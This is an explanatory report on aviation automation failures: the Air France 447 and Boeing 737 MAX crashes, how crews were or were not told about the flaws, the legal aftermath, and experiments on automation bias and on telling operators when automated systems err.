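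The official guidance was inconsistent about the stall warning, the signal that mattered most on flight 447. A pilot could easily have concluded from the notice that the warning was false, and a 2004 Airbus bulletin had listed an "undue stall warning" as a possible symptom of wrong speed or altitude readings. But Air France's training booklet listed the stall warning among the things that would help pilots through such a failure.

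All three pilots of flight 447 had practised responding to unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator within the previous 15 months, but the exercise was very different from the failure they faced.

| | Simulator exercise | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of flight | Climb after take-off | Cruise at 35,000 feet |
| Speed readings | All wrong in the same way | Failed at different moments |
| Messages on the screen | None | Many, but none that named unreliable speed |
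| Stall protection | Still working | Lost |
| Surprise | Little or none | Severe |

Air France and Airbus chose this scenario because crews cannot practise every version of the failure, and they considered a loss of speed readings close to the ground the most critical. But learning to recognise a failure that triggered no warnings during a climb did little to prepare a crew for one that set off warnings in cruise.

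Stall training had a similar gap. Pilots practised approaches to a stall at low altitude when they first qualified on the smaller A320, but did not repeat this when they moved to the A330. An Airbus training manual described training in recovery from unusual attitudes as superfluous because of the aircraft's protections, although iced probes remove those protections. The simulators could not have taught recovery from a full stall, because their makers had no flight data for it.

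### Four minutes and 23 seconds

Shortly after 02:00 UTC on 1 June, the captain left the cockpit to rest as the aircraft approached a belt of storms near the equator. A 32-year-old copilot was flying from the right-hand seat. A colleague with over twice as many flying hours sat on the left and monitored. The two discussed turbulence and whether they could climb above the cloud, but neither mentioned that ice crystals might block the probes.

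At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. As the aircraft rolled, the copilot on the right took the controls, corrected with large stick movements, and pulled the nose up. The speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The stall warning sounded twice, briefly. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said "we've lost the speeds" and then noted the change to alternate law, but neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure.

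As the aircraft climbed, the monitoring copilot told the flying copilot several times to go down. The nose came down somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. At 02:10:51 the stall warning began sounding continuously, and the flying copilot applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again. About 15 seconds later, all three displayed speeds were correct. The icing had caused false readings for only about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling.

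The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. When the captain returned at around 02:11:42, it was losing about 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning then stopped after sounding for 54 seconds, though the aircraft was still in a deep stall. The computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all measured speeds were below 60 knots, and the warning could not sound without them. When the copilot who was flying later pushed the nose down, correctly, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28.

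BEA simulated the first part of the sequence without the copilot's stick inputs. The aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its nose angle and altitude would have changed little. Leaving the nose where it was would have got the crew through most of the period of false airspeed readings.

The BEA attributed the copilot's abrupt first reaction to surprise, a tense atmosphere in the cockpit and a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. It was less sure why he kept pulling the nose up. He may have feared flying too fast, since one screen message gave a maximum speed and none gave a minimum. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the display, had also reappeared and at times indicated that the nose should go up. Pilots are supposed to switch the bars off under the unreliable-speed procedure. But Air France had split Airbus's procedure into two parts, and a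 crew that skipped the emergency part would find no reminder to do so in the other.

The aircraft's software could have helped the crew more. A check designed for events such as the icing of several probes triggered the change to alternate law. The check worked, but the pilots received no message identifying what it had detected, so they had to diagnose the problem from a series of secondary failures. Safety engineers rank a clear alert above training as a remedy, and the computers already had the information needed to provide one.

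A short instruction might also have helped, telling crews to keep the nose and thrust steady in cruise, expect the airspeed readings to return within minutes, and believe the stall warning. But a frightened crew might not have remembered it. The earlier crews survived mostly by flying gently, without using the procedure, so the case for practice at high altitude is stronger than the case for another notice.

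### The dispute over causation

Investigating judges dismissed the criminal case in 2019. Prosecutors appealed, according to Razom UA's *17 years after AF447 disaster* (2026), and Airbus and Air France went on trial in 2022 for involuntary manslaughter. The court acquitted both in April 2023. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the court found "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident.

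On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittals of Airbus and Air France and convicted both of manslaughter. It faulted Airbus for underestimating the sensor problem and failing to inform crews properly, and Air France for failing to train and inform its crews adequately. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe". Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum.

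The companies argued that the pilots' errors were decisive, and BEA's findings partly support them. The speed readings returned after about a minute, and the aircraft would have flown safely for most of that time without the copilot's inputs. Other Air France crews with much the same training had come through similar failures. But the findings also support the prosecution, because crews had repeatedly failed to recognise the problem or had disbelieved the stall warning, which made a badly handled event foreseeable.

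The hard part is deciding what this crew would have done with better information and training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five in 100 crews with the existing training would crash after such a failure, and only one in 100 with better training. Better training would then prevent four of every five crashes. For any particular crash, there would be an 80 percent chance that it would have made the difference:

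(5 − 1) / 5 = 0.8

That is a strong reason to improve the training, but it does not establish an indisputable link. The 2023 court's approach makes it very hard to convict anyone for failing to warn an operator, because it is always possible that the operator would have made the same mistake anyway. But if the companies were solely responsible, as the appeal court put it, it is harder to explain why so many other crews survived. The appeal court may have meant that the pilots' errors were a foreseeable result of poor preparation, which is more plausible than saying their actions made no difference.

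On the day of the verdict, Airbus said in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, which reviews only questions of law. Airbus pointed out that the conviction contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the position of the prosecutors at the first trial. Air France also announced that it would appeal, according to Statement's *Air France and Airbus Found Guilty over Fatal 2009 Rio Crash* (2026). News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no decision on either appeal.

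### New probes and new training

Within months, Air France replaced the old probe model throughout its fleet. At the end of August 2009, three months after the crash, EASA ordered airlines to remove that model from all A330s and A340s. The agency had left the change voluntary in March.

Training took longer to change. BEA made 41 recommendations, including some on pilot training, simulators, cockpit design and how airlines learn from incidents. By 2012 an international group under the Royal Aeronautical Society was working on better training for loss of control. It wanted pilots to practise avoiding, recognising and escaping such situations throughout their careers, in aerobatic aircraft as well as simulators. US investigators had also called for simulators that could reproduce a full stall, after a Colgan Air turboprop crashed in February 2009. Since December 2019, European rules have required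 new airline pilots to practise recovery in a real aeroplane before they qualify on their first airliner.

Handling surprise is the hardest thing to teach pilots. Airbus and Air France managers told the BEA that trainees soon find out which failures a simulator session contains and prepare for them.

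## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2012–2026: a flight-control function left out of the manual

Air France had sent its pilots a notice about iced speed sensors before flight 447. Most Boeing 737 MAX pilots, however, did not know that their aircraft had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. False sensor readings activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

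Much of the public evidence about what Boeing knew comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation. Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's conclusions are severe, but it quotes Boeing's emails, test records and interviews at length, so readers can judge much of the evidence themselves.

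### What MCAS did

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and chose to put new engines on its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so the larger engines had to go further forward and higher on the wing. At a steep angle of attack, their thrust then tended to push the nose up further, towards a stall. In one certification manoeuvre, a tight high-speed turn, pilots pulling back on the control column also felt the resistance slacken, although the rules require a smooth feel. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but found they did not solve the problem and turned to software.

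MCAS operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If a sensor reported too steep an angle of attack, the flight control computer moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It could do this again if the reported angle was still too steep. A working sensor's reading would fall as the nose came down, and MCAS would stop, but a sensor stuck on a false high reading would keep triggering it.

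Boeing had already put a gentler MCAS on an Air Force refuelling tanker, the KC-46.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors in use | At least two | One at a time, although the aircraft had two |
| Movement of the stabiliser | Once per activation, with limited power | Repeatedly, by up to 2.5 degrees each time |
| How a pilot could stop it | Pull back on the controls | Cut electric power to the stabiliser with two switches |

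The first MAX version of MCAS was also fairly mild. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed with a high angle of attack and a high G-force, as in a tight turn. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speeds. On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a version that worked at low speeds and could move the stabiliser more than four times as far. An aircraft slowing towards a stall is not under a high G-force, so Boeing dropped the G-force condition, which meant that one false reading from one sensor was enough to trigger MCAS.

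Boeing relied on a single sensor because its hazard assessment did not rate an unwanted activation as serious enough to need a second. Under FAA guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, but Boeing assumed that the pilots would recognise the problem and stop it, which made them the backup for the sensor.

Boeing engineers questioned this design. In December 2015, one who also did certification work on the FAA's behalf, as an authorised representative, asked in an email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had countered the pilot's adjustments, the same engineer again raised the effect of faulty sensor data. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, except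 that pilots could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabiliser far out of position. Participants in a review meeting on 22 June decided that no redesign was needed.

The FAA confirmed both concerns in its later review of the aircraft, listing the use of a single sensor as safety issue number one and the repeated MCAS commands as number two.

The questions did not reach the people in charge. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the 2016 redesign, he did not know that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Boeing later acknowledged to the FAA that it had not redone its failure assessments after the change.

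### The simulator test of 2012

In November 2012 a Boeing engineer emailed two test pilots about a recent simulator exercise in which the stabiliser moved without a command during a tight turn and each pilot had to stop it. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switches, and by then the aircraft was going too fast to recover. That pilot called the result "catastrophic", which the FAA defines as multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

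The engineer asked whether trained pilots who knew about the system would react fast enough for Boeing to rate the failure "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic", or whether Boeing should assume that some would not. Boeing chose the lower rating. In its internal requirements sheets for MCAS, the failure was hazardous "with pilot training to recognize the runaway and use of teamwork", but catastrophic if pilots took more than ten seconds to react.

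Boeing issued six versions of the sheet with this result between July 2015 and June 2018, the last over a year after the MAX entered service. At least four authorised representatives wrote, reviewed, approved or received copies. The committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, and Boeing said it had no record of giving the sheets to the FAA because no rule required it to. Teal learned of the result only while preparing for his interview in 2020. His superior, Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, had not known either.

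One slow reaction in two tries is too little data to estimate how often airline pilots would be slow. Statistically, the true share could be anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. The exercise also took place during a manoeuvre that airline pilots hardly ever fly, and before Boeing made MCAS more powerful. But it showed that even a professional test pilot could miss the four-second mark, and that the aircraft might not survive. Unlike the Army with Patriot, Boeing had measured, though only in two tries, how well operators would catch the machine's errors. It did not follow up the worrying result with a larger test.

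### The cost of simulator training

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training. The FAA ranks the training for such a move from Level A, which can consist of reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full flight simulator or an aircraft. Boeing aimed for no more than Level B, which a pilot can complete on a computer, and Teal called this a "design objective" of the programme.

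Under a contract from December 2011, Boeing had to cut the price of each MAX for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the clause alone could cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million. In July 2014, Boeing announced that pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA gave even provisional approval. The FAA estimated that the approved computer course would take about two hours.

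The goal also affected the aircraft's equipment. In 2013 an engineer proposed a computed airspeed reading that pilots could compare with the measured one, as on Boeing's 787. Managers rejected the feature because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training.

In May 2013 Teal listed the effects of MCAS among the risks to the goal of Level B training. Later that month a group of employees considered dropping the name, because "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost" through changed manuals and training. They also feared that calling MCAS a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name only inside the company and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function that also moves the stabiliser. An authorised representative agreed with this plan.

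The committee accepts that this description was technically accurate. Boeing protested in 2020 that it had never hidden MCAS from regulators. Some of its communications to them did name MCAS and call it new, as Boeing said, so the dispute is mainly about emphasis. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from several countries' regulators, concluded that Boeing had given information about MCAS in fragments to disconnected groups within the FAA. During certification, Boeing and the FAA produced 88 "issue papers" on features of the MAX that needed special attention, none of them about MCAS.

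### The request to remove MCAS from the manual

Leverkuhn and Teal approved the more powerful MCAS at about eight in the morning on 30 March 2016. At 11:16 that day Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed the part of the FAA that decides on pilot training, asking to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material because it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". This described the old version much better than the one just approved. An FAA official agreed to the request without knowing about the redesign.

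The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Forkner knew of it either, or whether anyone had coordinated the two events. Leverkuhn and Teal both thought someone should have told him, but neither was sure anyone had. Boeing says other FAA staff watched the expanded MCAS during flight tests. If so, the FAA's test staff had seen the new version while its training staff were making decisions based on the old one.

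Some airline staff had also heard of MCAS. In July 2014 Forkner and a colleague gave Southwest a 75-page presentation that included two slides on the first version of MCAS. Southwest did not pass this information on to its pilots. In January 2017 Forkner asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the table of differences between the old and new 737s as well.

When some foreign airlines asked about simulator sessions for the MAX in 2017, he argued against the sessions and talked at least one airline out of them. He was open with colleagues about the commercial purpose of his work, writing that December, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$."

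### The alert that did not work

The MAX was supposed to warn pilots of a bad angle-of-attack sensor by displaying "AOA DISAGREE" when the two sensors' readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, but on more than 80 percent of the aircraft the message could not appear.

The fault came from a repair to the display software. Boeing and its supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, had gone back and forth over whether the alert should depend on the AOA indicator, an optional dial that fewer than a fifth of the aircraft had. By early 2015 the alert did not depend on the dial, as Boeing wanted. Boeing then found that the alert could appear when one sensor was sending no valid data, which made the comparison meaningless. In July 2015 Collins fixed this by having the software check that the dial was on the display before showing the alert. On aircraft without the dial, the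 check always failed, so the alert never appeared. Boeing tested the new version and missed the problem.

Boeing discovered that the alert did not work in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. Engineers, pilots and an authorised representative reviewed the problem and decided to wait until 2020, when a software update was due for a larger model. Boeing drafted a notice to its customers but never sent it, and Collins wrongly believed that the airlines knew. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the faulty alert.

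Boeing said the alert was not necessary for safety, and the FAA agreed that its rules did not require one. But the FAA's acting head pointed out that once the alert was part of the approved design, every aircraft had to have a working one. In August 2018, a year after finding the fault, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. A pilot who relied on that manual and saw no alert would conclude that the sensors agreed.

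### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The refurbished replacement was miscalibrated, but neither a repair shop in Florida nor the mechanic noticed. Photographs he later produced to document the work showed a different aircraft.

MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on that evening's flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The captain logged the speed and altitude warnings but not the runaway stabiliser or the use of the switches, so the next crew flew with the same broken sensor without being told how to respond.

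They took off the following morning. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

The inoperative alert was a design weakness that helped to hide a current fault, the miscalibrated sensor. If the alert had appeared on the evening flight, it could have led the mechanics in Jakarta to the sensor overnight, although the pilots still would not have learned about MCAS from it.

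### Boeing's case for saying less

Boeing had some reason to leave MCAS out of the manual. Pilots did not operate MCAS and had no control labelled with its name. If it went wrong, it would move the stabiliser, and pilots already had a procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. That procedure uses the cutout switches, which stop the electric motor whatever is commanding it. Pilots who know the procedure therefore do not need to know the cause, and may lose time trying to work it out. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that the company did not want to give "more information than what is useful for the pilots". The flight on 28 October is good evidence for this view, since the procedure saved an aircraft whose crew had probably never heard of MCAS.

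But the procedure helps only if pilots recognise when to use it. In an ordinary runaway, the stabiliser moves towards one end of its range, whereas MCAS moved it for a few seconds, stopped, and later started again. Indonesia's investigators thought that a crew who did not know of MCAS might mistake this for Speed Trim working normally. The false sensor reading also caused wrong speed and altitude readings and set off other warnings, including the violent shaking of the control column that signals a stall. On the flight that survived, a third pilot, who did not have to fly the aircraft, recognised that the procedure was needed.

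Based on FAA guidance on runaway stabilisers, Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked for studies behind the guidance and found none. Accident records suggested that pilots can take much longer.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing's simulator tests of the assumption about how pilots would respond had not included the other alarms that a sensor failure would set off. The crews on the two accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight all responded differently, and the NTSB's chairman said they "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed". The board made seven recommendations to the FAA, which, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019),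 included better methods for checking such assumptions when pilots face several alerts at once.

Muilenburg's explanation is also incomplete. The employees who met in 2013 wrote about cost, certification and training, not about sparing pilots unnecessary detail. Their motives do not make his argument wrong, but they gave Boeing a reason not to test it.

### The notices of November 2018

On 6 November, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin for their manuals. Boeing warned that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the stabiliser push the nose down repeatedly during manual flight, for up to ten seconds at a time. It listed the other warnings pilots might see and told them to use the runaway stabiliser procedure, though they could first relieve the heavy control forces with the electric trim switches on the control column. The FAA made the instructions mandatory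 the next day.

For the first time, pilots had a description that connected the confusing symptoms to the procedure, which was probably the most useful thing anyone could tell them quickly. Neither notice mentioned MCAS, although the FAA had included the name in a draft before deleting it. On 10 November, after airlines asked questions, Boeing described MCAS to them in a separate message.

The airlines still did not know about the ten-second result, and neither did the FAA, which was deciding whether the aircraft could keep flying. In December Boeing told the agency that it had never used a simulator to test how a combination of failures leading to unwanted MCAS activation would affect a crew.

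That month FAA staff estimated that, without a software fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, with over 2,900 deaths. The agency nevertheless let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on the software. If the fleet flew for 45 years, 15 crashes would mean one every three years on average, or roughly a 13 percent chance of one in any five-month period. The chance would be lower in the early years, when few of the aircraft were in service, so the FAA could hope to have the fix in place before the next crash.

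The estimate was bad enough to justify grounding the aircraft, and it was probably too optimistic. The MAX had first crashed after 17 months in service, when the fleet was still small. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis.

On 30 January 2019, Boeing wrote to the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual remained valid and that MCAS did not affect pilots' knowledge, skills or flight safety. It proposed Level A training, in which pilots would only read about the function. The FAA answered on 1 March that the changes might need more than that. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed nine days later.

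### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The Ethiopian flight is the closest thing to a test of the November notices, which the airline had received four months earlier. The captain had flown the MAX for 103 hours but had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator, and the first officer had only 207 hours on any type of 737.

The left sensor failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. Ethiopia's investigators used the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next. MCAS pushed the nose down twice, and the pilots partly corrected it. About 35 seconds after the first activation, the first officer called for the cutout switches, and the crew used them. The notices prescribed this step, which the Lion Air crew had never reached.

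But the stabiliser was still well out of position. With the electric motor off, the pilots had to move it with a hand wheel, which they could not turn. The engines had stayed at take-off power, so the aircraft was flying very fast, and the air pressing on the tail made the wheel harder to move. The pilots then apparently switched the electric power back on. They made two brief nose-up corrections, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after take-off. All 157 people on board died.

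The notices seem to have helped the crew find the right switches, but the aircraft still crashed. Using the switches was safe only if the pilots had first brought the stabiliser most of the way back and kept the speed under control. Boeing's bulletin said pilots could move the stabiliser back first, but did not warn that their lives might depend on it. A simulator session would have shown the pilots how heavy the controls became.

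The NTSB later argued that the crew could still have recovered by managing the flight properly under the procedures of the time. That may be right, but it does not justify the decision to rely on a notice, because a safeguard has to work for the crews who fly the aircraft, including a copilot three months out of training. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

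The aircraft returned to US service at the end of 2020 with changes to its design and to pilot training, the first and last remedies on the safety engineers' list. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once each time they show a steep angle. Pilots have to practise handling an MCAS failure in a simulator, training that Boeing had spent years trying to avoid.

### The criminal cases and the 2020 law

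Forkner was the only person to stand trial over the MAX. Prosecutors accused him of deceiving the FAA's training officials and so defrauding Boeing's customers. Their best evidence was a message from November 2016, in which he told a colleague that MCAS now worked at low speeds and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Two months later he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the differences table. His lawyers replied that he had been describing a faulty simulator, that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign, and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him on all counts in March 2022.

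Forkner's acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove fraud. It does not settle what he knew, but it is consistent with the rest of the evidence. Different people at Boeing knew about the sensor, the ten-second result, the redesign and the alert that did not work, and it is hard to blame one employee for a failure of that kind.

Boeing itself never went to trial. In January 2021 it admitted to misleading the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay $2.5 billion in return for deferred prosecution. The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing offered to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. The department then asked to drop the case. The judge disagreed with the request but granted it in November 2025, according to *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025), a post on a Spanish technology blog. Boeing therefore had no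 criminal charge pending over the crashes at the start of 2026.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, changed the rules on disclosure. It requires airliner manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. They must also report any failure they expect to have hazardous or catastrophic results, even where the FAA has delegated the certification work to them. Flight manuals must describe these systems and explain what pilots should do when one malfunctions.

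Under this law, Boeing could hardly have justified withholding the ten-second result by saying that no rule required disclosure, and it would have had to include MCAS in the manual. It is less clear that Boeing would have had to disclose the inoperative alert. Boeing and the FAA both considered the alert unnecessary for safety, and a duty to disclose critical information applies only once someone has decided that the information is critical.

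## Experiments on telling operators where automation fails, 1993–2026

A description in a manual, such as the one the 2020 law requires for functions like MCAS, helps operators only to the extent that they can act on it. A missile crew told only that its system sometimes mistakes aircraft for missiles cannot tell whether to doubt one label in a thousand or one in two.

### What a "missile" label is worth

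All the numbers in this example are invented. An air defence system tracks 1,000 objects, of which 20 are missiles and 980 are aircraft. It detects 95 percent of the missiles and mislabels 2 percent of the aircraft as missiles:

Missiles labeled "missile": 20 × 0.95 = 19

Aircraft labeled "missile": 980 × 0.02 = 19.6

Chance that a "missile" label is right: 19 / (19 + 19.6) ≈ 0.49

The system rarely makes a mistake, but its "missile" label is right only about half the time because aircraft far outnumber missiles, as they did over Iraq in 2003. To work this out, the crew needs the error rates from the testers and the mix of traffic from the people planning the air campaign.

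With the same equipment and the same error rates, the value of the label changes enormously with the traffic:

| Missiles among 1,000 tracks | Missiles labeled "missile" | Aircraft labeled "missile" | Chance that the label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9% |
| 20 | 19 | 19.6 | 49% |
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 92% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |

Training can therefore mislead crews even if everything it teaches is true. If half the tracks in a simulator are missiles, trainees learn that the label is right 98 percent of the time. They may then go to a war in which the equipment looks the same but the label is right only half the time.

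A single accuracy figure can also mislead. When 20 of the 1,000 tracks are missiles, the system labels about 979 tracks correctly, so the manufacturer could truthfully call it 98 percent accurate. A crew that knew only this figure would probably trust a "missile" label far too much.

Knowing when the errors happen is more useful. Suppose nine in ten of the mislabeled aircraft are flying home along a known route, and only two of the 19 correctly labeled missiles approach along that route. A "missile" label is then right about 10 percent of the time on that route and about 90 percent of the time elsewhere. The crew can examine the doubtful labels and act quickly on the rest.

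### How people stop checking

Psychologists call it complacency when people check an automated system too little. Complacency can lead to two kinds of error, and the term "automation bias" covers both. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In a commission error, the operator follows the machine's wrong advice, as a Patriot crew does when it fires at a mislabeled aircraft.

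*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at their work. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions and missed some of them. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

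After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching what it missed. Participants who had nothing to do but monitor caught the failures very well, however reliable the routine was. People stopped watching when other work competed for their attention, as it usually does for pilots and missile crews, and they had no reason to check the machine again.

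In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions." Warnings and training can still be useful without preventing every error, and several experiments have made operators' errors much rarer. How much rarer depends on whether operators get a general warning, the automation's error rate, a description of when it fails, or practice with real failures.

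### A general warning

The weakest treatment is to tell people that the system can fail and they should check it. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared such a warning with practice. The participants were 24 engineering students in Berlin, one of whom the researchers later excluded for not following the instructions. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and graphs, but each reading took a mouse click and disappeared after ten seconds.

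The experimenters told all the students that the aid might fail and warned them to check it. Half then practised with an aid that worked perfectly. The other half practised with one that missed two of ten faults, and the experimenters told them which faults they had caught.

In the 100-minute test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80 percent missed it too, compared with 18 percent of those who had practised with failures. The groups were tiny (the percentages are consistent with 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11), but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

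The aid missed another fault soon afterwards, and this time only 22 percent of the warned students missed it. They had learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. Such a failure is harmless in a laboratory, but the first one that a missile crew or a pilot encounters may kill someone.

### A stated error rate

The Canadian researchers Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested what happens when users learn how reliable a soldier's version of IFF is. A unit on the rifle sends a laser signal, and a unit on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As with the Tornado, a missing reply does not prove that the target is an enemy. Bryant (2009) summarises the experiments in *Combat Identification (15au)*.

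To judge whether people relied on the device too much or too little, the researchers needed to know how much they ought to rely on it. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell enemies from friends from how readily the person shoots. Under this theory, if correct decisions carry no cost, a person should shoot only when

*P*(evidence if enemy) / *P*(evidence if friend) > (number of friends / number of enemies) × (cost of shooting a friend / cost of sparing an enemy)

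The left side is the strength of the evidence. In the missile example, a "missile" label is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5 times as likely for a missile as for an aircraft, but aircraft outnumber missiles by 980 to 20, or 49 to one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the label falls just short of justifying a shot. If letting a missile through is twice as bad as shooting down an aircraft, the threshold drops to 24.5 and the crew should fire. Crews therefore need guidance from commanders on how bad each mistake is, as well as on the error rate.

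Bryant reports that participants were poor at estimating the device's reliability for themselves, so some trusted a bad system and others distrusted a good one. When the researchers told them the true figure, their trust and reliance moved to appropriate levels. This is the best evidence that a number can correct trust and reliance in a way that a vague warning cannot. It also suggests that a soldier deciding whether to shoot should be told how often the signal in front of them is right, like the 49 percent in the missile example, rather than the system's overall accuracy.

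Where people see the reliability figure also matters. In a further experiment, the researchers showed reliability on the device's display. A graphic that faded as reliability fell helped participants tell friends from enemies, and they relied on the device more appropriately when one display combined its reliability with its answer. Soldiers can see a figure on the display when they need it, instead of having to remember it from a manual.

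Operators also have to weigh warnings about the machine against warnings about the enemy. In another experiment from the same project, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. When their instructions described a general threat, they reported more enemies and were slightly more likely to mistake a friend or civilian for one. The effect was marginal, but it suggests that briefings focused on incoming missiles could make a crew more likely to misidentify friends as enemies.

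### Reasons and conditions

Explaining why a machine fails can keep people from rejecting it altogether. In three studies, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) showed university students slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer. According to *The role of trust in automation reliance*, the students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

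This partly answers Hawley's worry that crews who hear about Patriot's errors might hold the system back in a heavy missile attack. But the explanation raised trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve it. A plausible reason for a mistake can apparently make people feel they have the problem under control without helping them spot the next one. Something similar seems to happen with modern medical AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explaining an AI's decisions does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations.

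Operators need to know when the machine fails as well as why. In *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise predictable failures of an automated car, then compared their responses to these failures with their responses to unpredictable ones, such as software errors. Before a predictable failure, the drivers changed where they looked, put their hands on the wheel sooner and took over sooner. All 16 drivers had the training, however, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the warning signs, some of which an untrained driver might also have noticed.

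A much larger experiment, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018), gave a less encouraging result. It tested 106 drivers on a track in cars with highly reliable but imperfect automation. After half an hour of uneventful driving, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed while looking straight at the object.

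These drivers were attentive and had been told about the limits, but that was not enough. The researchers concluded that the drivers had expected the car to deal with the obstacle and did not realise they had to act. DeGuzman's drivers had learned to recognise particular situations, which may be why they responded earlier, although the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. A Patriot officer who knows that the system can mislabel aircraft could make the same mistake, seeing a track move too slowly for a missile but still waiting for the computer to correct itself.

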